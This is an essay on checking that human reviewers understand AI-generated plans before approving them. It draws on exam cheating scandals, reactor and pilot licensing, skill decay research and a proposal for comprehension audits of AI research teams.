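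Limiting the number of attempts gives people a reason to cheat. The accounting firm KPMG gave its US auditors three attempts at each training examination. According to *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), anyone who failed all three had to repeat the training and could not do audit work until they passed. Staff also understood that failing could reduce their pay. At another large firm, EY, some of the auditors who cheated said they had been unable to pass after several attempts.

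The hospital can keep the limit and make the consequences of failing milder for the reviewer. After a second failure, for instance, the head of pharmacy could go through the plan with the engineer on Monday, or a colleague who understands it could take over the approval. Either option would delay the move but wouldn't need to appear in anyone's appraisal.

### Shared and leaked questions

In *In the Matter of Ernst & Young LLP* (2022), the SEC found that 49 EY auditors had sent or received answer keys to ethics exams for accountants between 2017 and 2021. Hundreds more had cheated on other courses they needed to keep their licences. Between 2012 and 2015, over 200 had exploited a software flaw that could let people pass with only one correct answer. The auditors blamed their workload and repeated failures to pass the exams. EY paid $100 million, partly because it had misled the SEC's investigators.

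KPMG's auditors e-mailed one another images of their answers. Some also changed the pass mark, which appeared in the link to each examination as, for example, "MasteryScore=70". A few passed with less than 25 per cent of the questions right. Junior staff did most of the sharing, but partners who led audits also asked their subordinates for answers. KPMG's $50 million penalty also covered its use of stolen information about inspections.

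Both firms had rules against cheating, and EY had warned its staff repeatedly. In June 2019 the head of EY's US firm reminded everyone that sharing answers was unethical and pointed to the penalty against KPMG. Another 91 auditors asked for, used or shared answer keys after that message. EY added no new controls to detect cheating during this period, so its experience suggests that warnings alone do little to prevent it.

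More than 500 people at KPMG's Dutch firm took part in exam cheating between 2017 and 2022, Ho reports in *US audit regulator imposes record penalty on KPMG Netherlands for exam cheating*. Some sat tests of individual knowledge together, according to CFO Dive. The US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, fined the firm $25 million. PCAOB (2024) says the cheating reached members of the management board, including the head of assurance, whom the regulator barred for life from working for the audit firms it oversees. The firm did almost nothing to investigate until a whistleblower came forward.

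The US Air Force had a similar scandal in 2014 among nuclear launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. Officers had texted each other the answers to a monthly proficiency test, and investigators implicated about 90 people, nearly half of the base's launch officers. The pass mark was 90 per cent, which many of them could probably have reached honestly. Deborah Lee James, then Secretary of the Air Force, said they felt driven to score 100 per cent because commanders used the scores to decide on promotions. The Air Force removed nine commanders, and the head of the missile wing resigned.

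These cases all come from organisations where somebody found cheating, so we can't use them to estimate how common it is. But they show that people whose competence matters a great deal, and who have much to lose, will share answers when a score affects their career or when they have to pass a test before they can do their work. The head of pharmacy would be in the second situation on Friday evening. A hospital should record only whether a reviewer passed, and keep the results out of decisions about pay and promotion.

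KPMG's other offence shows how to detect a leak. The oversight board inspects a sample of each firm's audits and keeps the selection secret until it notifies the firm. In 2016 a board employee read out the names of 13 selected KPMG clients to a former colleague who had moved to the firm. KPMG had already issued its reports on these audits, but its policy gave staff 45 days to finish the files. Senior staff used the time to have colleagues review the files of seven banks and suggest changes.

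The inspectors then found no faults in how KPMG had audited the banks' general allowances for bad loans, an area they had often criticised before. They singled out two of the revised audits as unusually good. After the leak came to light, the board inspected the audits of ten other banks and found faults in this area in six of them. An examiner can make the same comparison by mixing new questions with used ones. If reviewers get 95 per cent of the used questions right but only 60 per cent of equally difficult new ones, the used questions have probably leaked.

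New questions for every plan are the best protection, and an AI system can draft them cheaply, though a person must still check the answer key. Nobody has approved the hospital plan before, so its reviewers can't get the questions from an earlier reviewer. The risk of reviewers sharing questions is greater when a developer's AI system writes nearly the same plan for 50 hospitals and they all use the same questions. The developer could keep the seven targets and change the situations. KPMG now locks its files within two business days. A hospital that checks approvals afterwards should likewise lock the reviewer's notes before it announces which approvals it will check.

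### Answers from an AI assistant

An AI system can answer even new questions for a reviewer, who therefore no longer needs a colleague with the answer key. In November 2026 the top scorer in South Korea's tax accountant exam confessed that he had photographed the questions with a miniature camera, sent them to an AI system and read the answers on his phone. *Top tax accountant exam scorer admits to cheating using AI* (Jung, 2026) reports that he got 159 of 160 questions right in the first stage. He used the same method in the second, written stage and scored 663 out of 800, so asking for written answers doesn't prevent this kind of cheating.

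The top scorer's full marks in introductory tax law raised suspicion because most candidates averaged about 30 out of 100 (Ganglani, 2026, *South Korea faces an AI cheating scandal*). A more careful cheat would have made a few deliberate mistakes. Hürriyet Daily News' *South Korea probes top exam scorer after AI cheating confession* reports that he at first denied accusations of using smart glasses. He said he had been worried about his future and wanted to make his parents proud, and he faces a five-year ban from the examination. Korea Pro's *South Korea widens AI exam cheating probe as fairness concerns grow nationwide* (2026) reports that the government is now investigating this year's examinations for 528 kinds of qualification.

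Tests at work are easier to cheat on because nobody is watching. Accounting Times' *KPMG partner uses AI to cheat on AI test, faces fine* (2026) reports that a partner at KPMG Australia uploaded the training manual to an AI tool to answer a question in a test about using AI. The article counts this among 28 such cases at the firm since July 2025. KPMG's monitoring software detected the partner's cheating the month after it happened, and the partner had to pay A$10,000 and retake the test. If a hospital took a month to detect that a reviewer had cheated, it would already have erased its old database.

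Live conversation offers less protection than it used to. In 2025 Roy Lee, then a student at Columbia University, released a program called Interview Coder that showed candidates AI-written solutions during video interviews for programming jobs and hid them from the interviewer's view of the shared screen. An examiner who questions the head of pharmacy by video could face the same problem. Possible signs of hidden help are a pause of the same length before easy and hard answers, eyes that move as if reading, and fluent answers followed by confusion over a simple follow-up. But an honest reviewer may pause or look away too.

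The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), an international professional body, stopped trying to police remote exams. Since March 2026 it has required most candidates to attend in person, with exceptions for medical needs and for people without an available exam centre, according to Kingsley Napley's *Accountancy regulators confront AI cheating in exams* (2026). In China, several AI companies switched off photo recognition and question answering during the 2025 university entrance exam. A hospital could similarly block the reviewer's access to the planning system, but it could not block every other AI system on the reviewer's phone. Holding the check in a room without phones or internet access, with the plan on paper, is simpler.

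The check should not let reviewers answer with an AI assistant, even though they will have one on Saturday night, because the hospital wants a person who can notice when the AI system is wrong. If the system missed the allergy gap, a reviewer who relies on its answers to pass will miss it as well. Bodkin and colleagues, who proposed oral examinations for AI research teams, sensibly let people use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or to produce answers. Reviewers should still be free to ask an AI assistant about the plan before the check.

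### Examiners who help

The examiner on Friday evening is probably a colleague of the head of pharmacy and may want the weekend's move to go ahead. They could unintentionally coach the reviewer by asking, for example, "And the warnings won't cover new allergies during that time, will they?" They could also accept a vague answer because they assume the reviewer knows the rest. At the Dutch firm and at KPMG in the United States, some of the people who shared answers were in charge of quality or of other auditors' work.

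A second examiner who scores a recording can hear leading questions and how much of an answer came from the first examiner. Pass rates can also reveal leniency. If other examiners pass 80 per cent of reviewers at the first attempt, an equally strict examiner would pass 20 in a row only about 1 per cent of the time (0.8²⁰). Such a run is a reason to listen to the recordings, but it doesn't prove leniency, because the examiner may have had better reviewers or easier plans. The hospital should choose an examiner who doesn't report to the reviewer and has no responsibility for the schedule, which may mean borrowing one from another hospital.

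### Rehearsed accounts and last-minute study

A reviewer can also prepare a good explanation without learning what it means. Suppose the engineer tells the head of pharmacy that the examiner always asks about allergies, and that the right answer is "If the move stalls, the wards check allergies by hand." This is a good answer if the reviewer knows why it is right. In its training materials, KPMG similarly told auditors to give inspectors the "best first answer", because the firm believed first answers strongly affected whether inspectors found faults.

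The examiner can find out by asking a second question that depends on the first answer, such as "Which allergies would the wards have to check?" The warnings still work for allergies that the hospital recorded before the move, so the urgent ones are those that staff have entered since the wards switched. A reviewer who has only memorised the sentence may reply "all of them", which is safe but impractical and suggests they don't know which database the program reads.

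Bodkin and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional case drafted by an AI system. A team has built a program that runs AI experiments and automatically passes on the best result to other teams. The team's leader describes the design well and says the program leaves out any run that stops early. Asked to show where this happens, a colleague finds that the program instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could be selected as the best. Nobody in the room knows whether this has ever happened. Because the case is invented, it shows how follow-up questions are meant to work rather than how often they succeed.

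Last-minute study differs from reciting a script because people can learn a lot in an afternoon. Bodkin and colleagues still treat it as a threat to the test, because they want to establish whether people understood the work when they approved it, and someone who only studied it afterwards approved it without understanding it. They would give teams too little notice to fill gaps in their knowledge, and they ask people to say which answers rest on something they learned later.

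The check on the hospital plan comes before the approval, so it doesn't matter that the head of pharmacy learned about the allergy gap only that afternoon, or only because they expected a question about it. The hospital could even give reviewers the list of seven targets in advance. This would focus their study on what matters most, but passing would then be weaker evidence that they understand anything outside the list.

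A reviewer has learned from rehearsing when they can apply what they practised to a situation they haven't practised. If the head of pharmacy rehearsed a halt at step 25, the examiner could ask about a halt at step 33. By then step 31 has redirected the warnings to the new database, so new allergies trigger them again. A reviewer who still says that the wards must check allergies by hand has only learned to give that answer when they hear the word "halt". The knowledge also has to last until the hospital needs it, so a reviewer who crammed on Friday should answer another question on Saturday, before the wards switch.

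### What the countermeasures cost

Most of these measures also burden honest reviewers. After the South Korean confession, *Aspiring accountants face tougher odds as AI reshapes hiring* (Park, 2026) quoted a complaint that people who "played by the rules and worked hard" were suffering the consequences. In-person checks are hard on reviewers who work remotely or have a disability, and short notice is hard on those who have to collect children. Follow-up questions put pressure on anxious people and those answering in a second language, and a nervous silence can look like ignorance or like waiting for an AI assistant.

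Bodkin and colleagues ask auditors to allow for anxiety, disability and language, to give people time, and to repeat answers back to check that they have understood them. Repeating an answer could turn into coaching if the examiner completes a half-finished one. It would be safer to show the reviewer a written note of their answer and let them correct it. A reviewer who struggles to speak English under pressure could also answer in their first language. Extra time does little to help a reviewer cheat if there is no phone in the room.

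The examiner should ask every reviewer follow-up questions, so that a follow-up doesn't signal suspicion. The follow-ups will differ between reviewers, which makes scores harder to compare. The hospital can limit this problem by asking every reviewer the same first question on each target and keeping the follow-ups on that subject.

Bodkin and colleagues also propose that results should not affect performance reviews or lead to discipline. This addresses the motives that auditors and missile officers gave, but nobody has tried it in a comprehension audit. It may also have less effect on plan approvals, because a failure still delays the work and everybody will know whose answers caused the delay. Reviewers should be protected from blame for failing a check but not for sharing an answer key, because otherwise they could cheat without risk.

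The proposal to let auditors report a failure if they suspect cheating is more doubtful. Suppose 10 of 200 reviewers secretly use an AI assistant, and an auditor suspects 80 per cent of them and 10 per cent of the honest reviewers. The auditor will then suspect 8 cheats and 19 honest reviewers, so about 70 per cent of the suspicions will be wrong. If anxious people and second-language speakers pause more often, they will be overrepresented among the 19. A suspicious auditor can instead ask the head of pharmacy to put away any devices and answer a new question about the same target.

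## Certifying the reviewer or checking each plan

A hospital that approves one AI plan a year has time to question the reviewer about it at length, but a hospital that approves five a week will be tempted to test its reviewers once and then trust them. A reviewer who passes such a test earns a *certificate*, which covers every plan of a certain kind until it expires, whereas a comprehension check covers only one approval.

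A certified reviewer may still misunderstand a particular plan. Suppose the head of pharmacy is certified in database moves, and in every move they studied, the AI system redirected the allergy warnings before switching the wards. They may assume that the hospital plan does the same and approve it without noticing the gap in allergy warnings.

Someone can pass a check on a single plan while knowing nothing else. After an afternoon of coaching by the engineer, the hospital's finance director could probably meet all seven comprehension targets. But suppose the plan also overlooked a second program that reads the old database, one that warns about dangerous drug combinations. The examiner's targets would not cover it, and the finance director would have no reason to ask about it. A pharmacist who had worked through a few similar database moves might well ask which other programs use the old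 database.

### How reactor operators and airline pilots qualify

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the people who run nuclear reactors, and applicants must take a written examination and an operating test. According to the NRC's *Examination Schedule and Results*, operators answer 75 questions on the written examination and need 80 per cent to pass. Senior operators, who direct them, answer 100. They need 80 per cent overall and at least 70 per cent on the 25 questions written only for senior operators, so a high score on the general questions can't make up for a low score on the senior ones.

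The NRC's *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* (NUREG-1021) describes the operating test. A new operator first performs 15 tasks, mostly in the control room or a simulator, and says aloud what they are doing and seeing. Some tasks can't be completed the usual way, so the operator has to switch to another method in the plant's procedures. Then a crew works through two or three simulator scenarios of 60 to 90 minutes each.

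The simulator can show whether an applicant defers to a crewmate, which comprehension checks miss. If the applicant recognises a crewmate's mistake and doesn't correct it, the examiner may conclude that the applicant agrees with it. A hospital could copy this with a dry run for the reviewer and the engineer. The examiner would tell the engineer to propose carrying on after the test allergy warning has failed.

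Examiners also need to define failure precisely. The NRC warns against a standard such as "if pressure falls below 1,400 pounds per square inch, start the pump", because an operator who waited until the pressure reached zero would still meet it. The hospital's rule that the engineer must halt the move when the warning fails has the same flaw and needs a limit, such as "before the next step begins".

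Passing these tests qualifies an operator only temporarily. Under the licensing rules (Part 55 of Title 10 in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations), a licence expires after six years, or earlier if the operator leaves the job. It covers only one plant and the controls named in the licence. Operators must also work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. Those who work fewer must complete 40 hours under supervision, including a full tour of the plant, before they resume their duties.

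Operators also requalify in cycles of at most 24 months, with a comprehensive written examination and an annual operating test. They practise some emergencies every year, such as a loss of coolant or electrical power, and others every two years. The plant must offer an accelerated programme to operators whose results clearly show they need one.

Nuclear plants now run most of their operators' testing themselves. Until 1994, the NRC had to test each operator once during the six-year licence. It then dropped that requirement and left the testing to programmes it approves (NRC, 1994), though it can still inspect the plants' examinations or give its own. This arrangement is cheaper for the regulator, but an understaffed plant has a reason to pass its own operators.

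The rules may soon loosen. NRC's *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026) lists Part 55 among the rules under revision, and *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (Hale, 2026) reports that the agency wants more flexibility in licensing control-room staff. The newer Part 53 of the eCFR, written for advanced reactors, also limits each round of continuing training to 24 months, which gives the two-year cycle some support.

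Airline pilots face more frequent tests. Under the standard US rules, a captain must pass a proficiency check every year, usually in a simulator, and take another check or a simulator course in between. Captains also fly an annual *line check*, in which a check pilot watches them on an ordinary route. Pilots who have not made three take-offs and landings in the past 90 days must regain that experience before carrying passengers. Many airlines follow an alternative training programme that the regulator has approved for them.

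A simulator test shows what an airline captain can do when an engine fails, and a line check shows how the captain works on a routine flight. A certificate for plan reviewers would need both kinds of evidence. Examiners could test the reviewer with a dry run that goes wrong and watch them handle a routine plan.

### Whether passing an examination predicts good work

The pass rates that the NRC publishes each year for its licensing examinations don't show whether operators with higher scores run reactors more safely, and serious accidents are too rare to use for comparison. Medicine offers better evidence, because doctors take standard examinations and then treat thousands of patients whose outcomes researchers can compare.

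In 2014 John Norcini and colleagues compared the licensing exam scores of doctors who had trained abroad with their patients' outcomes in Pennsylvania hospitals. Each standard deviation increase on a test of clinical knowledge was associated with a 4 per cent lower risk of a patient dying. If 5 per cent of patients die, that amounts to about two fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. That difference matters across a whole health system, but it is too small to predict how one doctor's next patient will fare.

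Bradley Gray and colleagues found something similar in 2024 among recently trained hospital doctors in the United States. Patients of doctors who scored in the top quarter on the certification exam were about 8 per cent less likely to die within a week of admission than those of doctors in the bottom quarter. Supervisors' ratings of the same doctors at the end of their training did not predict patients' outcomes. A hospital should therefore be wary of certifying reviewers on a manager's recommendation.

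These comparisons don't prove that the abilities the examination tests save patients, because high scorers may also be more conscientious or have better colleagues. The comparisons probably understate the examination's value in one respect, because they leave out people who failed and never practised.

The medical examinations also cover a body of knowledge that doctors use every day. Nobody has shown that a certificate for plan reviewers predicts anything. A hospital that introduced one could test it by planting faults in plans, as it would to test a comprehension check.

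### How fast skills fade

A certificate records what someone could do on the day of the test. In 1998 Winfred Arthur and colleagues combined the results of 53 articles on how well people retain trained skills they don't use. The loss was close to zero right after training and reached 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person would by then do worse than about 92 per cent of people who had just finished training. Skills that depend on thinking and accuracy faded more than physical skills.

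Skills can also fade in people who go to work every day. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots' hand-flying had held up fairly well. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising failed instruments. Pilots who stayed mentally engaged while the automation flew had kept more of these skills.

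A plan reviewer is in a similar position, since they may approve plans every week and never have to halt a move or restore a database. Lin and colleagues, who proposed a minimum level of understanding for oversight, point out that a very reliable AI system makes this worse, because people have fewer failures to learn from. They call oversight a perishable skill and recommend regular drills without AI help. They don't specify how often to hold the drills and report no experiment, but their argument fits the pilots' results and the weak debugging of programmers who had relied on an AI assistant.

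Under the reactor rules, operators keep their licences active by working shifts, but they also rehearse emergencies every year because ordinary shifts seldom include one. A hospital could separate practice from testing in the same way, by counting routine approvals as practice in reading plans and, once or twice a year, giving every certified reviewer a dry run that goes wrong. That interval is a guess, and setting it properly would require measuring how fast reviewers forget.

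### A question before every prescription

The United States has checked individual decisions since 2006 through iPLEDGE, a programme that controls each month's supply of isotretinoin. The drug treats severe acne but can cause serious birth defects. For a patient who could become pregnant, the doctor confirms that they have counselled the patient and that a pregnancy test is negative. The patient then answers questions about the programme and about preventing pregnancy. A pharmacy can dispense the drug only after these steps, and the patient must collect it within seven days of the test.

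The programme has never clearly shown that these questions help. In 2011 Jaejin Shin and colleagues compared iPLEDGE with an earlier scheme, in which doctors put a sticker on the prescription to certify a negative pregnancy test. One large health system had 3.1 pregnancies per 1,000 courses of treatment under the earlier scheme and 2.7 under iPLEDGE. The difference could easily be due to chance, but with so few pregnancies, the comparison could also have missed a real improvement.

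National reports look more encouraging. Tkachenko and colleagues found in 2019 that reported pregnancies among people taking isotretinoin peaked at 768 in 2006 and ranged from 218 to 310 a year after 2011. But some pregnancies may go unreported, and changes in prescribing or contraception could account for some of the fall. Even if iPLEDGE caused all of it, the programme combines questions with counselling, pregnancy tests and a deadline, so the contribution of the questions is unknown.

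The questions also test what patients know, although the programme is meant to prevent pregnancies. A patient can know how to prevent a pregnancy and still forget a pill. This is less of a problem for the head of pharmacy's check, because the decision to approve a plan depends directly on understanding it.

The burdens are clearer than the benefits. When iPLEDGE moved to a new website in December 2021, many patients, doctors and pharmacists could not get into their accounts, and some patients had to interrupt treatment. Patients who missed the seven-day window for their first prescription had to wait 19 days to try again. In 2023 the Food and Drug Administration told the drug's makers to remove that wait and let patients take some pregnancy tests at home.

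A hospital that makes approvals depend on a check needs a fallback for when the checking software fails. The safest is an examiner with the questions on paper. If staff can waive the check whenever the software is down, they will probably claim it is down when they are busy.

Repetition is also a risk. A patient on isotretinoin answers questions on the same subject every month. Lin and colleagues describe how people come to give formulaic answers to such prompts, and suggest using them only when a task is new, uncertain or high-stakes. If the head of pharmacy faced a full check for every small database move, they would soon start clicking through the checks, and they might do the same with the one on the hospital plan.

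### Choosing between the two

A certificate makes most sense when a reviewer will see many similar plans, because the same knowledge applies to all of them and there is time to notice a mistake the reviewer keeps making. A per-plan check makes more sense when the plan is unusual, because the certificate examination can't have covered it, or when nobody can undo the plan, because finding the mistake later won't help.

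| Kind of plan | What the hospital should require |
|---|---|
| Routine and reversible | A certificate, with checks on a random sample of plans |
| Unfamiliar but reversible | A certificate in the subject and a check on this plan |
| Has a step that nobody can undo, or could injure patients | A certificate in the subject and a check on this plan, however familiar it looks |

The last two rows include both certification and a check on each plan, because a check on the plan does not give the finance director a pharmacist's background. If no certificate exists for a new kind of plan, the hospital could ask for relevant experience instead.

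The AI system that wrote a plan is a poor choice to decide which row it belongs in, because it may call the plan routine when the steps have familiar names. The hospital can use a written list of systems, much as a reactor licence names the controls an operator may use. A plan counts as routine only if it touches no system outside the list, contains no irreversible step and can't affect what doctors see when they prescribe. The engineer checks the plan against the list before it reaches the reviewer and, if in doubt, treats it as unfamiliar.

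Suppose the head of pharmacy usually approves five small moves a week, such as transferring a ward's stock list or a supplier's catalogue, and the hospital keeps the old copy for a month each time. A certificate covers these routine moves. The hospital plan belongs in the last row because it erases the old database at step 38 and changes which allergies doctors get warnings about. The head of pharmacy needs the full check on Friday evening even after approving 200 moves without a problem, since they could not have learned about the allergy gap from any of those moves.

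### Letting the reviewer's record set the rate

The hospital still has to decide how many of the routine moves to check, and it can base that number on the reviewer's results. In 1943 Harold Dodge, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published a method of this kind for factories. Inspectors examine every item until a set number in a row have no defects, then examine only a random fraction. They go back to examining every item as soon as they find a defect.

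A hospital could check every routine plan until the reviewer passes ten in a row, and then check one in ten. If the reviewer misses a critical target, the examiner goes back to checking every plan. The hospital should choose which plans to check after the reviewer has signed but before the AI system starts work. The reviewer then has to read each plan as though it might be checked, and a failure can still stop the move.

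Consider a reviewer who misunderstands a critical target in 20 per cent of plans. On average it takes them about 42 plans to pass ten in a row:

(1 − 0.8¹⁰) / (0.2 × 0.8¹⁰) ≈ 42

The examiner then checks one plan in ten. Each plan has a 2 per cent chance of being both checked and misunderstood, so the examiner finds the next failure after about 50 more plans, five of which are checked. Over the whole cycle, the examiner checks (42 + 5) / (42 + 50), or about 51 per cent, of the plans. The table gives the same calculation for better reviewers, assuming that mistakes are independent and that checks always detect them.

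| Plans the reviewer misunderstands | Plans the examiner checks | Plans misunderstood and never checked |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12% | 1.8% |
| 10% | 24% | 7.6% |
| 20% | 51% | 9.8% |

The rule concentrates checks on the reviewers who need them, without anyone having to judge reviewers in advance. At 250 routine plans a year, a strong reviewer would face about 30 checks and a weak one about 127. The rule also gives reviewers a reason to understand plans, because passing saves them time.

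But the last column shows that a reviewer who misunderstands one plan in ten will approve most of those plans unchecked. This is partly because they have a 35 per cent chance of passing any ten checks in a row (0.9¹⁰). The hospital can tolerate these approvals when it keeps the old copy for a month, but not for plans like the erasure, which should stay outside the scheme.

If a reviewer keeps returning to full checks, more checks won't solve the problem. After, say, the third return in six months, the hospital should suspend the reviewer's certificate and arrange training, like the accelerated programme for reactor operators. It should also examine the plans, because several reviewers starting to fail in the same month may mean that the AI system has begun to write less clearly.

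### When plans change faster than the syllabus

Certification relies on next year's work resembling this year's. Even for reactors, the syllabus lags somewhat, because the NRC bases each written examination on the catalogue of knowledge and abilities that is current when the plant requests an outline, which can be 18 months before the examination. This works because reactors change slowly and the rules in the eCFR require operators to keep up with changes to the plant's design, procedures and licence between examinations.

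An AI system can change much faster than a reactor. A new version might combine steps that used to be separate, or use a program that older versions could not, so a reviewer certified on the old plans may look for dangers in the wrong place. Bodkin and colleagues, who proposed oral examinations for AI research teams, raise a deeper objection. Existing licences, such as those for reactor operators, certify that people understand engineered systems with well-established principles, and nobody understands advanced AI systems that well.

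That objection is weaker for the hospital than for an AI laboratory. The head of pharmacy has to know what happens to patients when a database goes read-only, and databases are well understood. They don't have to explain how the AI system arrives at its plans. The objection is stronger if the AI system makes decisions during the weekend instead of following fixed steps, because then the reviewer is also approving choices the system hasn't made yet.

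The hospital can therefore certify reviewers on lasting knowledge and leave the rest to other checks. Lin and colleagues say that anyone who signs off on AI work should first show that they know the subject well enough to spot faulty reasoning, and that general AI literacy is not enough. For database moves, lasting knowledge would include which programs depend on which records, how to recover from a bad conversion, and who can stop a move, because a new version of the AI system changes none of these.

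When the AI system changes, the hospital can treat the update like a failed check and examine every routine plan until each reviewer has again passed ten in a row. At five plans a week, that takes at least two weeks. If the developer updates the system every two weeks, reviewers will never return to the lower rate, and the hospital will in effect be doing per-plan checks. It could limit full checks to updates that alter the plans. To find out whether an update does this, the engineer gives the old and new versions the same ten past requests and compares the steps they propose. Ten requests may not reveal a change that affects only unusual plans, though.

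The hospital may be unable to keep anyone qualified. Lin and colleagues suggest redesigning the work, narrowing what the human reviewer is responsible for, or giving that responsibility to people who can handle it. In the hospital plan, the AI system could leave out the erasure, so the old database stays available in read-only form. The database engineer could erase it a month later, after comparing the records of far more than 500 patients, and the head of pharmacy would no longer have to approve a step that nobody can undo.

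## Auditing a sample of approvals in depth

An examiner who checks routine plans has time to ask only a few prepared questions about each. If those questions don't cover something the reviewer misunderstands, the examiner will miss it on this plan and probably on the next 50. The hospital could instead choose a few approvals a year and spend days on each. In a *comprehension audit*, independent examiners question the people responsible for a selected piece of work in a long oral examination.

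A few long examinations can reveal more than many short ones if the short ones all miss the same thing. Suppose that in 10 per cent of the hospital's 250 routine approvals a year, the reviewer has a gap that shows only when someone follows up an answer. An examiner who asked only fixed questions would find none of these 25 gaps, even after asking about every plan. Auditors who picked 22 plans at random and followed up every answer would have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one. They would leave most of the gaps undiscovered, but finding even one would show the hospital that its ordinary checks were missing something.

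Quick questions can also miss doubts. About half of the developers in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* rated their understanding of AI-generated code as highly as their understanding of their own code, yet three of those interviewed were certain that no amount of effort would make the two equal. These answers don't strictly conflict, because the ratings were about particular tasks and the interviews were about code in general.

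### From selection to appeal

Bodkin and colleagues designed comprehension audits for the companies that build the most advanced AI systems. The auditors examine a *contribution*, a piece of work that changes the company's products or beliefs, such as a new dataset or an experiment and its conclusions. One contribution may include many pull requests or the results of hundreds of AI agents working at once. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is responsible for all of it, however much an AI system did.

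The auditors need to know the company well before they question anyone, so they would work inside it for months with access to its code and training materials. This matches the second of four levels of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which range from time-limited audits of a system to continuous verification meant to withstand deception. Auditors at that level may interview staff about how the company's processes work in practice. Bodkin and colleagues know of no existing scheme in which auditors would test whether staff understand what they are building.

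The auditors follow the company's work as it happens and select contributions within a fixed budget. Without telling the contributors, they then read the designs, code, results and records of decisions, looking for signs that somebody understood the work when they approved it, and draw up topics and possible follow-up questions. They may use AI to learn about the work but must know enough to run the meeting themselves. If the risk looks low or the evidence of understanding looks good, they can stop there and write a *screening report*, which gives their reasons but no grade.

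The auditors tell the contributors about the audit only when they want to schedule a meeting. The contributors' organisation proposes who will attend, and the auditors check the names against the record of who did the work and can insist on others. The meeting must follow soon enough to prevent cramming. If it doesn't take place in time, the auditors record that they could not assess the contribution, and the company must hold the contribution back until they can.

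The meeting lasts at most about ninety minutes. The auditors ask what the contribution does, why the team built it that way, what it depends on and how it fails. They can go beyond their list of topics to follow up on an answer. The depth they require depends on the subject. The right-hand column applies the same tiers to the hospital plan.

| Required understanding | At an AI company | For the hospital plan |
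|---|---|---|
| Deep | Design, behaviour of the software, how the team made its decisions | What happens to allergy warnings if the move halts |
| Good familiarity | Main findings and analysis of the results | What the comparison of 500 patients found |
| Limited | Why an AI model behaves as it does internally | How the AI system arrived at its order of steps |

At the lowest tier, contributors need to know only as much about how modern AI models work inside as the rest of the industry does. This addresses the objection that nobody can explain those inner workings.

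The auditors then pass the team, fail it or give it a conditional pass. One member's knowledge can make up for gaps in another's, but the team fails if it has one critical gap or a pattern of weak answers. It gets a conditional pass, with a deadline for improvement, if the weakness is in a less important part or the person who understood that part has left. For important systems, Bodkin and colleagues suggest giving people who build on a departed colleague's work about two months to understand it.

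After a failure, the company pauses the release of every system that depends on the contribution, including internal releases. An executive takes responsibility for the repair, and the pause ends once the auditors have verified it. If a unit fails repeatedly, it loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw the affected releases.

Contributors can ask for corrections to a draft of the report, and they or their managers can appeal to a review board. The board relies mainly on the record of the original meeting, because the team could study before a second one. The pause stays in force during the appeal. This is the safer default, but a mistaken failure could then delay a release until the board decides, so the company should set the board a deadline.

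A hospital could use a smaller version of this audit. Auditors from another hospital would pick a routine move that the head of pharmacy approved last week, prepare for a few days and then hold the meeting. Since the hospital keeps the old copy for a month after a routine move, it could still reverse the move if the auditors found a serious misunderstanding.

### What a follow-up question can find

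The proposal includes two invented cases. In one, a team's leader said that its program left out unfinished experiments, when it actually filled in their missing scores. AI systems had written about 70 per cent of the code in six weeks. The company's ordinary checks would have revealed little, because the code passed its automated tests and colleagues had reviewed every pull request at the usual speed. The auditors chose the team because its output had tripled while reviewers' comments per line had fallen.

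The leader described the whole design accurately and could justify it. The program combined several measures into one score because separate thresholds had held up too many experiments. The mistake emerged only when the auditor asked to see the code for excluding unfinished runs. The team passed on design but failed on its software's behaviour. It therefore failed overall, because this code decides which models other teams receive. The team now has to find out whether an unfinished run was ever selected, fix the program and show that it understands the corrected version.

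An examiner can use the same follow-up on a plan. If the head of pharmacy says that allergy warnings will work throughout the weekend, the examiner can ask which step ensures this. The plan has no such step, and a reviewer who looks for one will notice that it's missing.

In the other case, an engineer noticed that one test result had swung by six points, reran the test on a different machine and reported the second result. The engineer could not justify discarding the first result and had not logged the problem in the company's tracking system. The team still passed because the engineer knew what had happened and what remained unexplained. Bodkin and colleagues treat the engineer's other failings as poor judgement, which calls for recommendations.

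This distinction gives people less reason to hide their mistakes. But it will be hard to apply, because an engineer who thinks a second run proves the first was an outlier may not understand what a second run can show. Two auditors could easily grade that case differently.

### Falling comments in open-source projects

Bodkin and colleagues also looked for signs that people are paying less attention to code. They studied pull requests in 2,135 public projects from 224 organisations that develop AI, comparing the first three months of 2024 with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. They found traces of AI tools in none of the pull requests from the 2024 period and in about 17 per cent of those from the last three months of the later period. The true share is higher, because many tools leave no trace.

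Among 337 regular contributors, the median person submitted about 6,300 lines of code in the first quarter of 2024 and 17,700 in the second quarter of 2026, an increase of 183 per cent. Reviewers still looked at about 80 per cent of the requests without traces of AI, roughly the same share as before, but their comments per thousand lines on these requests fell from 3.96 in early 2024 to 1.82 in June 2026. The rate for requests with traces of AI was 1.44.

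Most of this fall comes from larger code changes rather than fewer comments. Based on the monthly figures for requests without traces of AI, reviewers wrote about 1.45 comments on each request they reviewed in early 2024 and about 1.10 in June 2026, a drop of roughly a quarter. Over the same period, the average reviewed request grew from about 370 lines to 600. A reviewer who writes fewer comments on a much larger change may well be examining it less closely. But some of the extra lines could be routine or machine-generated code, which the researchers did not exclude.

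The share of requests reviewed by people fell most for 42 accounts that use automation to submit very large numbers of requests, from about half in early 2024 to 20 per cent in June 2026. But in projects that were active in every quarter of the study, the share was still 44 per cent in June, so part of the decline comes from a change in which projects the figures cover.

None of these figures measures understanding. Reviewers may discuss a change in a meeting, or leave no comments because they understood it and found nothing wrong. AI companies may also review their private code differently from public projects. Bodkin and colleagues use such figures only to decide where to look, because a team can review everything, as the invented one did, and still have nobody who understands how its program scores an unfinished run.

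### How many audits are enough

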